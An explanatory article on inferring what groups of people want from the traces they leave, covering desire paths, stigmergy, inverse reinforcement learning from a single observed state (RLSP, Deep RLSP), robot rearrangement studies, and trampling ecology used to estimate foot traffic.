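# Inferring collective preferences from traces left by many uncoordinated people

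## What traces are and what they are asked to show

People wear paths into grass, push chairs together in shared rooms, and leave purchases, clicks and edits in databases, mostly without consulting one another. Inferring collective preferences from these traces means working out what the people who left them wanted, then using that to decide for the whole group, including those who left none. Town planners have long done a version of this with footpaths. AI researchers took it up later as a way for machines to learn preferences that nobody has stated.

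Suppose a thousand people care about a campus lawn. Six hundred are students who cut across it from their hall to the library. Three hundred are residents who sit on the grass and want it intact. The other hundred use wheelchairs, cannot cross grass, and need a paved route from the bus stop to the library. The only visible trace on the lawn is a strip of bare earth that the students wore between the hall and the library. A visitor who knew only the lawn would guess that people wanted a path there, and would miss what the residents and wheelchair users want.

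### Traces, desire paths and stigmergy

A trace is a lasting change that someone's action leaves in a physical or digital environment, whether or not the person meant it as a message. Gagnol, Mounet and Arpin (2018), in *De la piste animale aux lignes de désir urbaines*, use the word more narrowly, for the prints of a moving body, and they observe that people and animals mostly leave these without intending to. Their interviews with hunters and naturalists in the French Alps also show how much prints depend on the ground. Prints don't form in hard snow and lose their shape in wet snow; one naturalist thought only a fresh layer less than ten centimetres deep was ideal for following wolves. Traces on the lawn depend on the ground too. Walking marks turf, but the same six hundred students could cross a stone plaza on that spot every day without leaving a visible mark. Even on turf, grass that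 a resident has flattened by sitting on it may be upright again by morning.

A desire path is an unplanned path that repeated walking or riding has worn into the ground. According to Gagnol and colleagues, people may take one that isn't the shortest way because it is safer or more pleasant, or because it avoids a staircase or a tunnel.

Once a path exists, it can also affect the people who come later. This kind of effect is called "stigmergy", a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959, from the Greek *stigma* (sting or goad) and *ergon* (work), to explain how termites rebuild a nest. A colony's work looks well coordinated although each insect seems to pay its nestmates little attention, a puzzle that *A Brief History of Stigmergy* traces through earlier theories of insect society. Grassé proposed that the half-finished nest coordinates the work. A certain arrangement of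 building material prompts a termite to add more, which changes the arrangement and prompts the next act, by the same termite or another. In the translation of Grassé's words in *Introduction to stigmergy*, the worker "does not direct his work, but is guided by it". Biologists have yet to agree on exactly what the termites respond to, according to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*.

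*Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes the principle in terms of any agent, not just insects, whose work leaves a trace that stimulates further work. Theraulaz and Bonabeau count human dirt tracks as an example. Holland and Melhuish distinguish active from passive stigmergy. In active stigmergy the trace alters what the next agent does, as when a new student sees the bare strip on the lawn and takes it for the way to the library. In passive stigmergy the trace alters only the outcome, as when a driver steers one course along a muddy track but the wheels slide into ruts that take the car along another. In both cases, the tracks people leave are not independent evidence of where each of them wanted to go. Students wear away the grass partly because they want to reach the library and partly because earlier walkers have already worn a path, a feedback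 that models of trail formation simulate.

### Votes, survey answers and signals

Planners now call a worn path a "desire line", but the phrase originally named a survey result. In 1942 traffic engineers in Detroit asked workers in ten industrial areas and the central business district about their commutes. They drew lines on a map between the zones where trips began and ended, with thicker lines where more people travelled. Deutsch (2013), in *The Origins of Metropolitan Transportation Planning in Travel Demand Forecasting, 1944-1962*, identifies these as the first desire-line charts, which makes the usage older than the 1950s date that Gagnol and colleagues give. MacLachlan, in *The Coordinate Method of O and D Analysis*, a paper from the California highway department, defined a desire line as a straight line from origin to destination "without regard to the existing street pattern or any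 physical obstacle".

The term was only later applied to paths worn into the ground. The earliest printed example in Word Spy's *desire line* entry is from a 1987 article about rebuilding Central Park in New York. Turner, in *Desire Lines are a key principle in landscape architecture*, remembers hearing the term from a landscape architect around 1970, so the spoken usage may well be older. The Land Reader's *Desire path* entry reports that the phrase does not appear in the philosopher Gaston Bachelard's *The Poetics of Space*, which is popularly credited as its source. Turner also rejects that attribution.

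The two meanings would produce different pictures of the same campus. An interviewer using MacLachlan's method would ask the wheelchair users where they were going and draw a straight line from the bus stop to the library, across any grass in between, even though no such line exists on the ground. The chart would show the residents' wish to sit still on unbroken turf little better than the lawn does, because it records only trips.

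The chief advantage of a survey over a trace is that researchers can question people who have left no trace and ask about routes that nobody has built. But answering takes very little effort, and answers shift with the wording of the question. Walking a route takes at least some effort, and the person walking it wanted to get somewhere.

A vote also differs from a trace in that voters know the question, choose from a stated list, and have one ballot each, and a rule announced beforehand turns the count into a decision. None of this is true of footsteps across a lawn. A student who crosses the lawn four times a day treads on it twenty times in a five-day week, while a classmate who visits the library only on Fridays crosses it perhaps twice, and neither is trying to express an opinion on paving.

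People also leave deliberate signals, such as a coat on a chair. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in a review of research on how people read their physical surroundings, describe small, easily moved objects that people put down to claim a seat or keep others off a path. These objects work because the next person infers that someone put them there on purpose, not because they physically block the way. They are also traces under the broad definition, but they need a more cautious reading. Unlike the students, a resident who lays a row of sticks across the bare strip has an audience in mind and may lay more sticks than the grievance deserves.

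### From behaviour to wishes

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason for the designer of an AI system to use such indirect evidence. Whoever sets a machine a task must specify what to do and also the much larger range of things not to do, which people forget to mention because the world around them already satisfies those wishes. In the paper's example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and does not think to mention the vase in the way. She has been moving about the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Most careless ways of moving would have broken it, so the robot can infer that she cares about it. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, draws this kind of inference for one person in small simulated environments.

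Traces are also plentiful and easy to collect. Highway planners in MacLachlan's day sent interviewers into people's homes, but two researchers studying informal footpaths across Detroit's vacant land could compare satellite images. Bridge Michigan reported that they found 5,680 paths totaling 157 miles in 2010.

A value-learning system (an AI system that infers what people want from evidence instead of starting with a complete goal) needs a few ideas from economics and machine learning to get from such traces to wishes. A *preference* is a ranking. Someone prefers one outcome to another if they would rather have it. Economists speak of *revealed preference* when they infer the ranking from what people choose instead of what they say. A student who crossed the grass when she could have taken the pavement has revealed a preference for the grass route, on that occasion and among the routes open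 to her. A wheelchair user who stayed off the lawn because she could not cross it has revealed no preference about it.

A *reward function* is a rule that scores states of the world by how much a person wants them. Shah and colleagues use a simple form, a weighted sum:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is a list of features of the state s, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. For the campus, the features might be minutes spent walking, square metres of unbroken grass, and whether a paved route runs from the bus stop. A hurried student has a large negative weight on minutes and weights near zero on the other features, while a resident has a large positive weight on grass. The same features can therefore describe all three groups, with a different θ for each.

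Reinforcement learning, the ordinary kind, starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* goes the other way, starting with behaviour and searching for a reward function that would make it likely. For this it needs a *behaviour model*, an assumed probability that a person with given aims acts in a given way. Perfect rationality makes a poor one. If people always took their best option, a single student strolling round by the pavement would refute the idea that students like the shortcut. Shah and colleagues, following earlier work, assume *Boltzmann rationality* instead, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

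P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

Q(a) is the total reward that the person can expect after choosing option a, and the sum runs over all the options b, including a. Suppose the grass route saves two minutes and a student loses one unit of reward per minute of walking. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent, that she crosses the grass. The probability would be about 54 percent if the shortcut saved ten seconds, and over 99 percent if it saved five minutes. An observer runs the calculation backwards. If the observer sees 88 trips in a hundred cross the grass and knows that this saves two minutes, a loss of about one unit of reward per minute fits best.

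The inferred weight depends heavily on the assumption. A student who hardly minds the extra minutes and one who minds them but is absent-minded might both cross the grass six times in ten, and the formula would assign both the same low weight. A bare strip is also much poorer evidence than a tally of trips, because it contains no count of crossings and no sign of the students who took the pavement. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of what someone did. Inferring preferences from a trace requires a further assumption, a *trace model*, which gives the probability that certain actions would leave that trace.

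### Three questions

A planner looking at the lawn has to find out what happened, what each person wanted, and what to do for all of them. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner divide the reading of traces into detecting that somebody was there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why they did it. The first two concern what happened, and the third concerns what each person wanted. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner do not address what to do for a group.

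People are rather good at working out what happened from physical traces. In studies that Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review, participants reconstructed sequences of movement from a small pile of cookie crumbs, and could judge whether one person or several had left a set of traces. They were also less likely to infer that a person had made an orderly arrangement when gravity could have produced it. The same caution applies to grass, since a bare strip might lie over a drain or mark where a van once drove. Footprints and a route from one door to another make it more likely that the students wore the strip.

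But we can know that many people walked from the hall to the library without knowing what they wanted. They may have been saving time, avoiding a pavement that floods or runs beside a noisy road, or following the strip because it was there. A paved shortcut would suit the students who are saving time, while mending a drain might satisfy those avoiding a flood.

The Detroit footpaths led to a dispute of this sort. Joshua Newell, one of the two researchers, told Bridge Michigan that the paths document "where residents vote with their feet" and express how neighbourhoods want the land used. Donna Givens, who runs a development group in one of the areas studied, called the research patronizing. The people she talked to about vacant land spoke of lost housing, value and safety, and never of footpaths. One resident, Candace McGlown, complained about having to take shortcuts to walk home past broken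 sidewalks. Nobody disputed where the paths ran. They are good evidence that people needed to get places on foot, and Newell is right that planners should know this. His stronger claim, that the paths show how residents want the land used, does not follow. Someone who cuts across an empty lot may still much prefer a house on it and a decent sidewalk in front.

Knowing what people want also does not settle what to do. In Greenwich Park in London, an old path to the town centre survived the formal layout of the 1660s, and Turner notes that people still use it. The landscape architect Geoffrey Jellicoe nevertheless recommended removing it because it disfigures the grass parterre that André Le Nôtre designed, an objection that more evidence of use would not have answered.

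Suppose the campus planner has interviewed everyone, knows all three wishes exactly, and has the money for one paved route. Paving the students' strip would please six hundred people, spoil the lawn for three hundred and do nothing for the wheelchair users, since the strip begins at the hall rather than the bus stop. The students' route wins on a headcount. If the planner puts the worst-off first, the route from the bus stop wins, because without it the hundred wheelchair users cannot reach the library, while the students would lose two minutes. Going by headcount and putting the worst-off first are both *aggregation rules*, procedures that turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. The planner cannot choose between them by studying the worn grass.

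Some campuses have waited for paths to form and then paved them, basing the decision about what to build directly on where people walked. On this lawn, that method would not even count people's preferences fairly. Only students left visible traces, so support for paving the strip would look unanimous, when it is actually 60 percent.

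## Inferring one person's aims from the state they left behind

In the simplest case, one person acts alone and unobserved, and an observer arrives afterwards and sees only the result. Shah and colleagues worked out this case in 2019, using the example of the household robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase.

### Summing over possible pasts

Call the state of the room when the robot arrives s₀. Alice has been moving about in the room for T steps, and the robot has watched none of them. It does know how the room responds to actions: stepping on the vase breaks it, and nothing mends it. For any guess at Alice's weights θ, the robot can work out how probable a particular past would be, where a past is a full sequence of states and actions:

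p(past | θ) = p(first state) × Π [π(action | state, θ) × p(next state | state, action)]

The product runs over the T steps. The factor π is the behaviour model, here Boltzmann rationality. The last factor describes the physics of the room and serves as the trace model. Many pasts could have ended in the same room, so the robot adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

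The best estimate of θ is the one that makes this total largest.

Suppose Alice made a single trip across the room and had three equally short routes, one of them through the vase. Let w be the weight she puts on a broken vase. If w is 0, she takes each route equally often and the vase survives with probability 2/3. If w is −3, she breaks it with probability e⁻³/(2 + e⁻³), or about 2 percent, so it survives about 98 percent of the time. Finding the vase intact is therefore about one and a half times as likely if w is −3 as if w is 0, so one trip gives only weak evidence that she cares about the vase.

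A house of cards is much stronger evidence of Alice's preferences than an unbroken vase, which would stay intact if everyone ignored it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) points out that a visitor who has never seen a house of cards still knows not to knock it down, because cards don't stack themselves and nobody would stack them without caring about the result. If Alice had no interest in card houses, few likely pasts would end with one standing.

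To find the best θ, the algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. Inverse reinforcement learning already shows how to change θ so as to make one known past more likely. Here the past is unknown, so the algorithm computes that change for every past that fits and averages the results, weighting each past by its probability:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ)

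The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. In the example with three routes, no past that fits the evidence contains a broken vase, while someone with w = 0 would break the vase a third of the time. The gradient is the difference, 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so w goes down. Without a prior, w would keep falling forever, because a stronger dislike always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. In their tests, Shah and colleagues used a prior, a bell curve centred on zero, which keeps weights small unless the evidence supports large ones. With a standard deviation of one, w would settle at about −0.28.

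Listing every possible past soon becomes impractical, because five possible actions over twenty steps give about 95 trillion sequences. Dynamic programming avoids this by working forward one step at a time and storing only a few running totals for each state, including the probability of being there. This makes the exact calculation practical, but only in a world small enough for a computer to list all its states.

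### What the algorithm recovered

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would mostly stand still. The calculation assumes that Alice was steering towards what she wanted, so s₀ tends to come out as the best state available, and doing nothing preserves it. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a dissertation on the method, calls this a "status quo bias". To get the robot moving, Shah and colleagues added the inferred weights to those of a stated task:

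θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

The number λ sets how much the stated task counts.

The researchers built five small grid environments, one of them in two versions, and compared the algorithm with three alternatives. The first followed only the stated task. The second also penalised any departure from the features of s₀. The third used relative reachability, an existing penalty on actions that put other states out of reach. Penalties on change can block things people want. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a robot that, when asked for coffee, buys a cup because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker.

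| Test | Stated task only | Penalty on any departure | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Batteries, easy | Passed | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Passed |
| Batteries, hard | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
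| Far-away vase | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for any departure from s₀ broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it was. Simulating the past instead produced a negative weight on breaking the train and no weight on its position, which did not help explain s₀.

In the apple test, the robot had no stated task. It found two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples in baskets, and continued picking them. Neither penalty could produce this behavior, since a penalty can only restrain a robot. Shah and colleagues doubt that such initiative is always welcome, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

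In the battery test, a train stops unless someone replaces its battery. One of two batteries was missing and the train was running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train running and that she disliked batteries, because the two wishes were hard to distinguish on this evidence. The mistake about batteries did no harm here, since the robot still delivered the remaining battery, even in the hard version, where its stated task mentioned only the purple door.

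The inference method failed with the far-away vase. No sensible route from Alice's starting corner to her goal went near the vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her from finding it intact, and walked straight through it. The penalties did better because they don't depend on Alice's route. The lack of wheel tracks on the campus lawn is uninformative for the same reason as the intact vase.

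Shah and colleagues designed each environment to bring out one property, so passing five of the six does not measure how often the algorithm would succeed in general. The apples test and the hard battery test still show that it can infer preferences that no penalty on change could have revealed.

### When the history is unknown

In these tests the robot knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues then repeated them with a robot that treated every starting state as equally likely. It inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases, because in many of the newly possible pasts Alice had no chance to break one. It also put less weight on apples, because the basket might have held one or two from the beginning. The robot still behaved well in both environments, and it now avoided the far-away vase too. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through that vase,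 so finding it intact was now evidence that she cared about not breaking it.

Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that considering more pasts keeps the algorithm from relying too heavily on a few. But Alice had started in the corner and never had to avoid breaking the vase. The robot did the right thing based on a history that didn't happen, and it could just as easily have protected something she wanted gone.

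The assumed length of the past matters more. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had acted for fewer steps than she really had, its results got worse, because one or two actions could have served almost any goal. Assuming too many steps had a mixed effect. A vase that survives a hundred steps is better evidence of care than one that survives ten, so the algorithm still inferred what the robot should not do. But picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that Alice hardly wanted apples, so the robot assigned little value to picking them. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have with the stated task alone.

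The same problem would arise on a lawn with only one student. If she arrived last month and has already worn a faint line across the grass, she probably values the shortcut. But if she has lived there for ten years, the same line suggests that she seldom uses it.

### An untrodden carpet

Alice's room had carpets too, but walking on them left no marks, so s₀ held almost no information about whether she liked doing so. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a carpet that does show marks. A robot can reach its goal by crossing this carpet or by taking a paved path. Because the carpet is pristine, the robot infers that people have deliberately kept off it and that it should do the same.

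This inference can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person has made the crossing ten times, choosing afresh each time, and any step on the carpet would leave a visible mark. A walker who is indifferent steps on the carpet in half of crossings, and so leaves it pristine with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A walker who avoids the carpet, stepping on it in 5 percent of crossings, leaves it pristine with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A pristine carpet therefore favours avoidance over indifference by about 600 to 1. An observer who had thought indifference a hundred times as likely as avoidance would now think avoidance about six times as likely as indifference.

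This result depends on there being ten crossings and on the carpet showing every step. After one crossing, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.5, or less than 2 to 1. If only one step in ten leaves a visible mark, the indifferent walker marks the carpet on 5 percent of crossings and has a 0.60 probability of leaving it pristine after ten. The careful walker's probability is 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95, so the ratio drops to 1.6 to 1.

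Even the full 600 to 1 is evidence only that the person habitually avoids the carpet, whatever the reason. Someone who has no feelings about carpets but takes the paved path 95 percent of the time because it is quicker would leave the carpet in exactly the same state. To tell this person from someone who cares about the carpet, the robot would need to know how long each route takes.

The carpet arithmetic adds up the probabilities of pasts, as Shah and colleagues do. Jeon and colleagues propose a shortcut, which treats the final state as something the person picked from a list of all possible states:

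P(s₀) = exp(β R(s₀)) / Σ exp(β R(s))

R(s) is the unweighted average reward over all the pasts that end in s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The two methods can disagree. Suppose two final states, A and B, each have two possible pasts. The pasts leading to A have rewards of 4 and 0, and those leading to B have rewards of 2 each. The averages are equal, so the shortcut makes A and B equally likely. If there are no chance events and β is 1, summing over pasts gives A a probability of about 79 percent, because a person who chooses fairly well will probably take the past with reward 4.

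The sum better describes how a state comes about, since people take sensible routes more often than clumsy ones. The shortcut's advantage is that it treats the state as a choice from a set of options, which is also how Jeon and colleagues describe demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. A robot can then multiply the probabilities of a tidy room and a spoken instruction to estimate the person's reward from both, provided that the two are independent once that reward is fixed.

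### Simulating backwards

A real room has too many states to list. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact sum with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, starts at s₀ and works backwards. One neural network predicts the last action, another predicts the state before it, and repeating these two steps produces a plausible past. The last action depends on what the person wanted, so the algorithm has to keep retraining the first network as its estimate of θ changes.

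Each update takes three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from s₀ and add up the features of the states along the way.
2. From the earliest state reached, simulate forwards with a person who has the currently estimated reward, and add up the features again.
3. Change θ in proportion to the first total minus the second.

Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases. The backward runs begin with an intact vase, and a broken vase can't be mended, so the vase is never broken in these runs. In the forward runs, Alice breaks it. Because of this difference, the update lowers the weight on broken vases. The updates stop when the two kinds of run agree.

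The 2019 algorithm also relied on handwritten features, such as the number of broken vases. If the researchers had left vases off the list, the robot could not have learned to protect them, however much evidence it had. Lindner and colleagues trained a network to compress states into a short list of numbers and used those as features, learning them mostly from recordings of random movement. They could not learn the features from s₀ alone, because a sufficiently flexible network would reward only that exact state. In the grid worlds, where nothing marks a door as important, they went back to handwritten features and recovered the desired behaviour wherever the exact algorithm had.

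The harder tests used simulated bodies in a physics engine. Lindner and colleagues trained a controller on the true reward, took one or more states from its movements, and used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from them. Given a single state of a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, Deep RLSP inferred a reward that led to an average score of 5,730, compared with 13,361 for the original controller. Reconstructing the past made the result worse for running, since a much simpler method that only rewarded similarity to the observed state scored 12,443.

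Deep RLSP did better at balancing a pole, averaging 303 out of 1,000 from a single state, while the similarity method scored 6. But the standard error was 299 over three runs, which suggests that one run went well and two failed. GAIL, an established imitation method, scored the full 1,000, but it was also given one recorded action and its result.

The best evidence for backward simulation comes from balancing the cheetah on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do this fairly well from one state, although the cheetah sometimes fell over, and the simpler rewards based on similarity produced nothing like it. Deep RLSP needed fifty states to closely match a jumping skill. Lindner and colleagues judged both skills by watching videos, because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive.

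These states also contain more information than a trace usually does, because they include the speed of every joint and show the body in the middle of the action. A strip of earth worn bare by a student records neither. The experiments show that a computer can reconstruct a past without listing every possibility, and the need to list them was the main obstacle in 2019. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work on marks that people leave behind. Deep RLSP also still needs a simulator of the environment.

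*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made backward sampling far more efficient for a related problem, guessing which of several goals a person in a still picture is heading for. An earlier method simulated journeys forwards and discarded those that missed the person's observed position, which took over 300,000 samples per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. Chandra and colleagues borrowed a computer graphics technique that traces light backwards from the camera instead of forwards from every lamp, and needed about ten samples per goal. In three behavioural studies, their model's guesses matched people's judgements. Their method also starts from a picture that still includes the person.

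### Real shelves and unstated instructions

Research on household robots has since tested the basic idea on real people's arrangements. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of objects in one setting, such as a pantry or a fridge. A program then received five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to put the remaining objects where that person had put them. The best program, built on a 2023 version of GPT-4, chose the right surface 59 percent of the time.

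Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that earlier arrangements and the current shelf together are more informative than either alone. Their comparison doesn't isolate this very well. A program that used only earlier arrangements scored 44 percent, but it was given just one of the five. A program that used only the current shelf scored 37 percent, but it didn't use a large language model. Another program without one scored 23 percent even with both kinds of evidence. A language model's general knowledge about pantries may account for much of the difference.

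Exact matching is also a harsh test, because people often have several acceptable places for the peanut butter, and human raters tolerated most variations. The best program's sensitivity to accidents is more worrying. If someone once left a mug in the fridge, the program can treat that as a preference for keeping mugs there.

With a language model, nobody has to write the features by hand, but users can't easily see which ones it relied on. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) returns to an explicit list of four kinds of reason for an object's place: spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense. A person can inspect and correct such a list, though it would still omit any reason that fits none of the four kinds.

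Assistants that run on language models now face the vase problem in other forms. For example, a user asks one to delete old documents to free up space, but doesn't mention the active projects or the files with no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (*Implicit Intelligence*, 2026) wrote 205 scenarios of this kind, in which the assistant could discover the unstated requirement by exploring a simulated device. The best of the 16 models they tested met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. That figure dates from February 2026, and newer models have appeared since. It also understates how often those models would handle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all their trial models passed.

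Other researchers have tried to relax the assumptions in the behaviour model. An observer cannot separate a person's aims from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so the observer has to make assumptions about the mistakes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer using a model that ignores his schedule would conclude that he likes the mess.

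In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumed behaviour model. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each, so that it learned to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. It did this well even from very poor demonstrations. But the method assumes that later users behave like those in the training data. It also needs recordings of what people did and a supply of people whose aims are already known, and a planner with one worn lawn has neither.

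Boltzmann rationality also assumes that people know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what they like. A new student might try four routes to the library in her first week before settling on one, and an observer who treated those early footprints as near-optimal choices would misread her preferences.

### Good conditions that nobody made

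Shah and colleagues illustrate a limit of their method with oxygen, which people want to breathe but did not put in the air. Every past that the algorithm can reconstruct ends with the same oxygen whatever Alice's weights are, so its presence is not evidence that she cares about it. They considered this a minor problem for household robots but thought it might become important for more capable systems.

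*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons why the present state of the world, and the way it would develop without a new AI agent, contain information about what people want: people have already improved the world, they will go on improving it, and evolution has adapted their preferences to the planet they live on. Simulating Alice's past relies only on the first of these reasons.

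Marklund and colleagues use this information to define how badly an agent has done. Their baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Their orthogonal value is what people would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their wishes, such as one where every state is random. A robot that breaks a vase ends up slightly below the baseline. An agent whose results fall most of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value has undone much of what made the world good for people, whether they created those conditions or found them.

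An observer can use the definition to measure the damage, but not to identify which conditions to protect. Suppose the residents sit on the campus lawn because it is sunny. None of them caused the sunshine, and sitting in it leaves no lasting mark. A planner could reconstruct every footstep on the grass and still see no objection to a library extension tall enough to shade the whole lawn.

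## Estimating how many people a trace represents

Alice had her room to herself, so the robot never had to work out how many people its evidence came from. Many people use a lawn, and a planner needs a rough idea of how many students take the shortcut before she can weigh it against anything else. She can't read that number directly from a bare strip.

A turnstile's count rises by exactly one each time somebody goes through, but the wear a footstep adds to grass depends on the plants, how wet the soil is and how worn the spot already is. The grass also grows back. Even a perfect record of footsteps would give the number of passes, not the number of people, and some people cross far more often than others.

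### What trampling does to plants

Most of the measurements come from ecologists who wanted to protect wild land from hikers. *Experimental trampling of vegetation. I. Relationship between trampling intensity and vegetation response* (Cole, 1995) covers 18 types of vegetation in five mountain regions of the United States. Walkers weighing about 70 kilograms, in lug-soled boots, made a fixed number of one-way passes along each lane, usually 25, 75, 200 or 500. The lanes were half a metre wide and a metre and a half long, and one in each set was left untrodden. Cole measured the surviving plant cover two weeks and one year after the trampling, as a share of the original cover, and corrected for changes in the untrodden lane.

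In most of the 18 types, a curve described the result best:

Y = A − BX + CX²

Y is the surviving cover and X the number of passes. Each pass usually destroys less cover than the one before, though in a few vegetation types the relationship was a straight line. The formula only summarises what happened up to 500 passes. Beyond X = B/2C it wrongly predicts that cover increases with more trampling, so it is unsuitable for estimating the traffic on a very worn path.

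The number of walkers a worn patch represents depends heavily on the plants growing there. In *Experimental trampling of vegetation. II. Predictors of resistance and resilience* (1995), Cole reported that 25 passes cut the cover of a mountain fern to 33 percent of its original extent, whereas a low alpine sedge lost substantial cover only in the 500-pass lanes. A thinned patch could therefore mean a couple of dozen walkers in the fern but several hundred on the sedge.

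Some grassland is tougher still. Cole's earlier *Recreational Trampling Effects on Six Habitat Types in Western Montana* found the usual curve in five kinds of forest, but a fescue grassland lost no significant cover until walkers had made 1,600 passes. Cole also redrew the results of older experiments on 22 plant communities. The only one that did not lose cover fastest at the start was a grassland of Idaho fescue and *Poa pratensis* (Kentucky bluegrass), a common lawn grass. The campus lawn may well take hundreds of crossings to show wear too. In the Montana plots, exposing much bare soil also took far more trampling than killing plants did. The students' bare strip is therefore decent evidence of heavy use, but a group that crossed elsewhere a few dozen times a week might leave no visible mark.

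Trampled vegetation also recovers. Pescott and Stewart (2014), in *Assessing the impact of human trampling on vegetation*, pooled 188 measurements of recovery from nine randomised experiments. Vegetation that was less resistant to trampling tended to recover more, partly because it had more to regain. Plants with buds at or below the soil surface recovered better than other plants. The number of passes had little detectable effect on recovery, but 500 passes may still do more harm than 25, because Pescott and Stewart could not analyse immediate damage from the published data. They also found signs of publication bias, which would make average recovery look better than it is.

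How much an old path has grown back depends more on what grows there than on how many people once used it, which makes it hard to estimate past use from regrowth. Damage sometimes increases after people stop walking there. In one low shrub that Cole tested in Washington State, cover kept declining for a year in every trampled lane, so a late observer would have seen more damage than an early one from the same trampling.

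### Wear and regrowth in one equation

A planner needs some way to put wear and regrowth together. Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, offered one in 1997 as part of a model of how trails form in parks and on campuses. For a single spot, their ground equation is:

dG/dt = (G₀ − G)/T + I(1 − G/Gmax) × (rate of passages at that spot)

G describes how comfortable the ground is to walk on, which improves as feet flatten the vegetation, so it can serve as a measure of wear. G₀ is the ground's natural state, and Gmax is the most worn it can get. I is the wear that one passage adds to fresh ground. The bracket after I shrinks as G approaches Gmax, so a footprint on a nearly bare path adds almost nothing. T is the trail's durability, the time it would take wear to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value if everyone stopped walking.

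Set G₀ to 0 and Gmax to 1, and suppose that n people a day pass the spot, each of them once. Then:

dG/dt = −G/T + nI(1 − G)

Wear stops changing when regrowth removes it as fast as walkers add it, which happens when G/T = nI(1 − G). Multiplying by T and collecting the terms in G gives the steady state:

G = nIT / (1 + nIT)

If IT = 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, wear settles at 6/7, or 0.86, with 600 walkers a day and at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, with 50. The busier path has 12 times the traffic of the other but looks only 2.6 times as worn. Doubling its traffic to 1,200 would raise its wear only to 0.92, a difference few people would notice.

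To get from wear back to traffic, turn the formula round:

n = G / ((1 − G) × IT)

Small errors in judging wear produce large errors in the traffic estimate, especially on the busiest paths. If the planner can judge G to within 0.05, her estimate ranges from 40 to 62 walkers a day on the quiet path, which is tolerable, but from about 420 to 980 on the busy one. If the grass has gone completely, G is 1 and the formula gives no upper limit.

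She also has to know the product IT, because wear at the steady state depends only on n times IT. Closer inspection of the strip therefore can't distinguish 600 walkers on one patch of turf from 300 on a patch where trails last twice as long, perhaps because it is shaded.

Timing can distort the estimate even more. Suppose T is 30 days and the planner visits after a 30-day vacation in which nobody crossed the grass. Wear on the students' strip has dropped from 0.86 to 0.32. If she assumes this is a steady state, she will conclude that 46 people a day use the path, when 600 use it in term time.

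Helbing and colleagues compared their simulations with photographs of real trail systems, including one on a Stuttgart campus, and the layouts matched well. This supports the model as an account of where trails form, but it is much weaker support for using wear to count people, because the researchers were still estimating realistic parameter values from video. In the equation, the first footsteps also do the most damage, which fits Cole's forests but not his grassland, where the loss became significant only after 1,600 passes. The steady-state calculation also holds n fixed, although in the full model existing paths attract walkers.

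### Choosing what to measure

Soil loss would have been a misleading measure of traffic on mountain-bike trails in Nerang National Park, in the Australian city of Gold Coast. Smith and Pickering (2024), in *Assessing the Environmental Impacts, Condition and Sustainability of Mountain Biking Trails*, compared 40 points on official trails with 40 on informal trails, which riders had made themselves. Over six months, the official points averaged 372 rides and the informal ones 56. Yet the average cross-section of lost soil was 246 square centimetres on the official trails and 260 on the informal ones, a difference well within chance.

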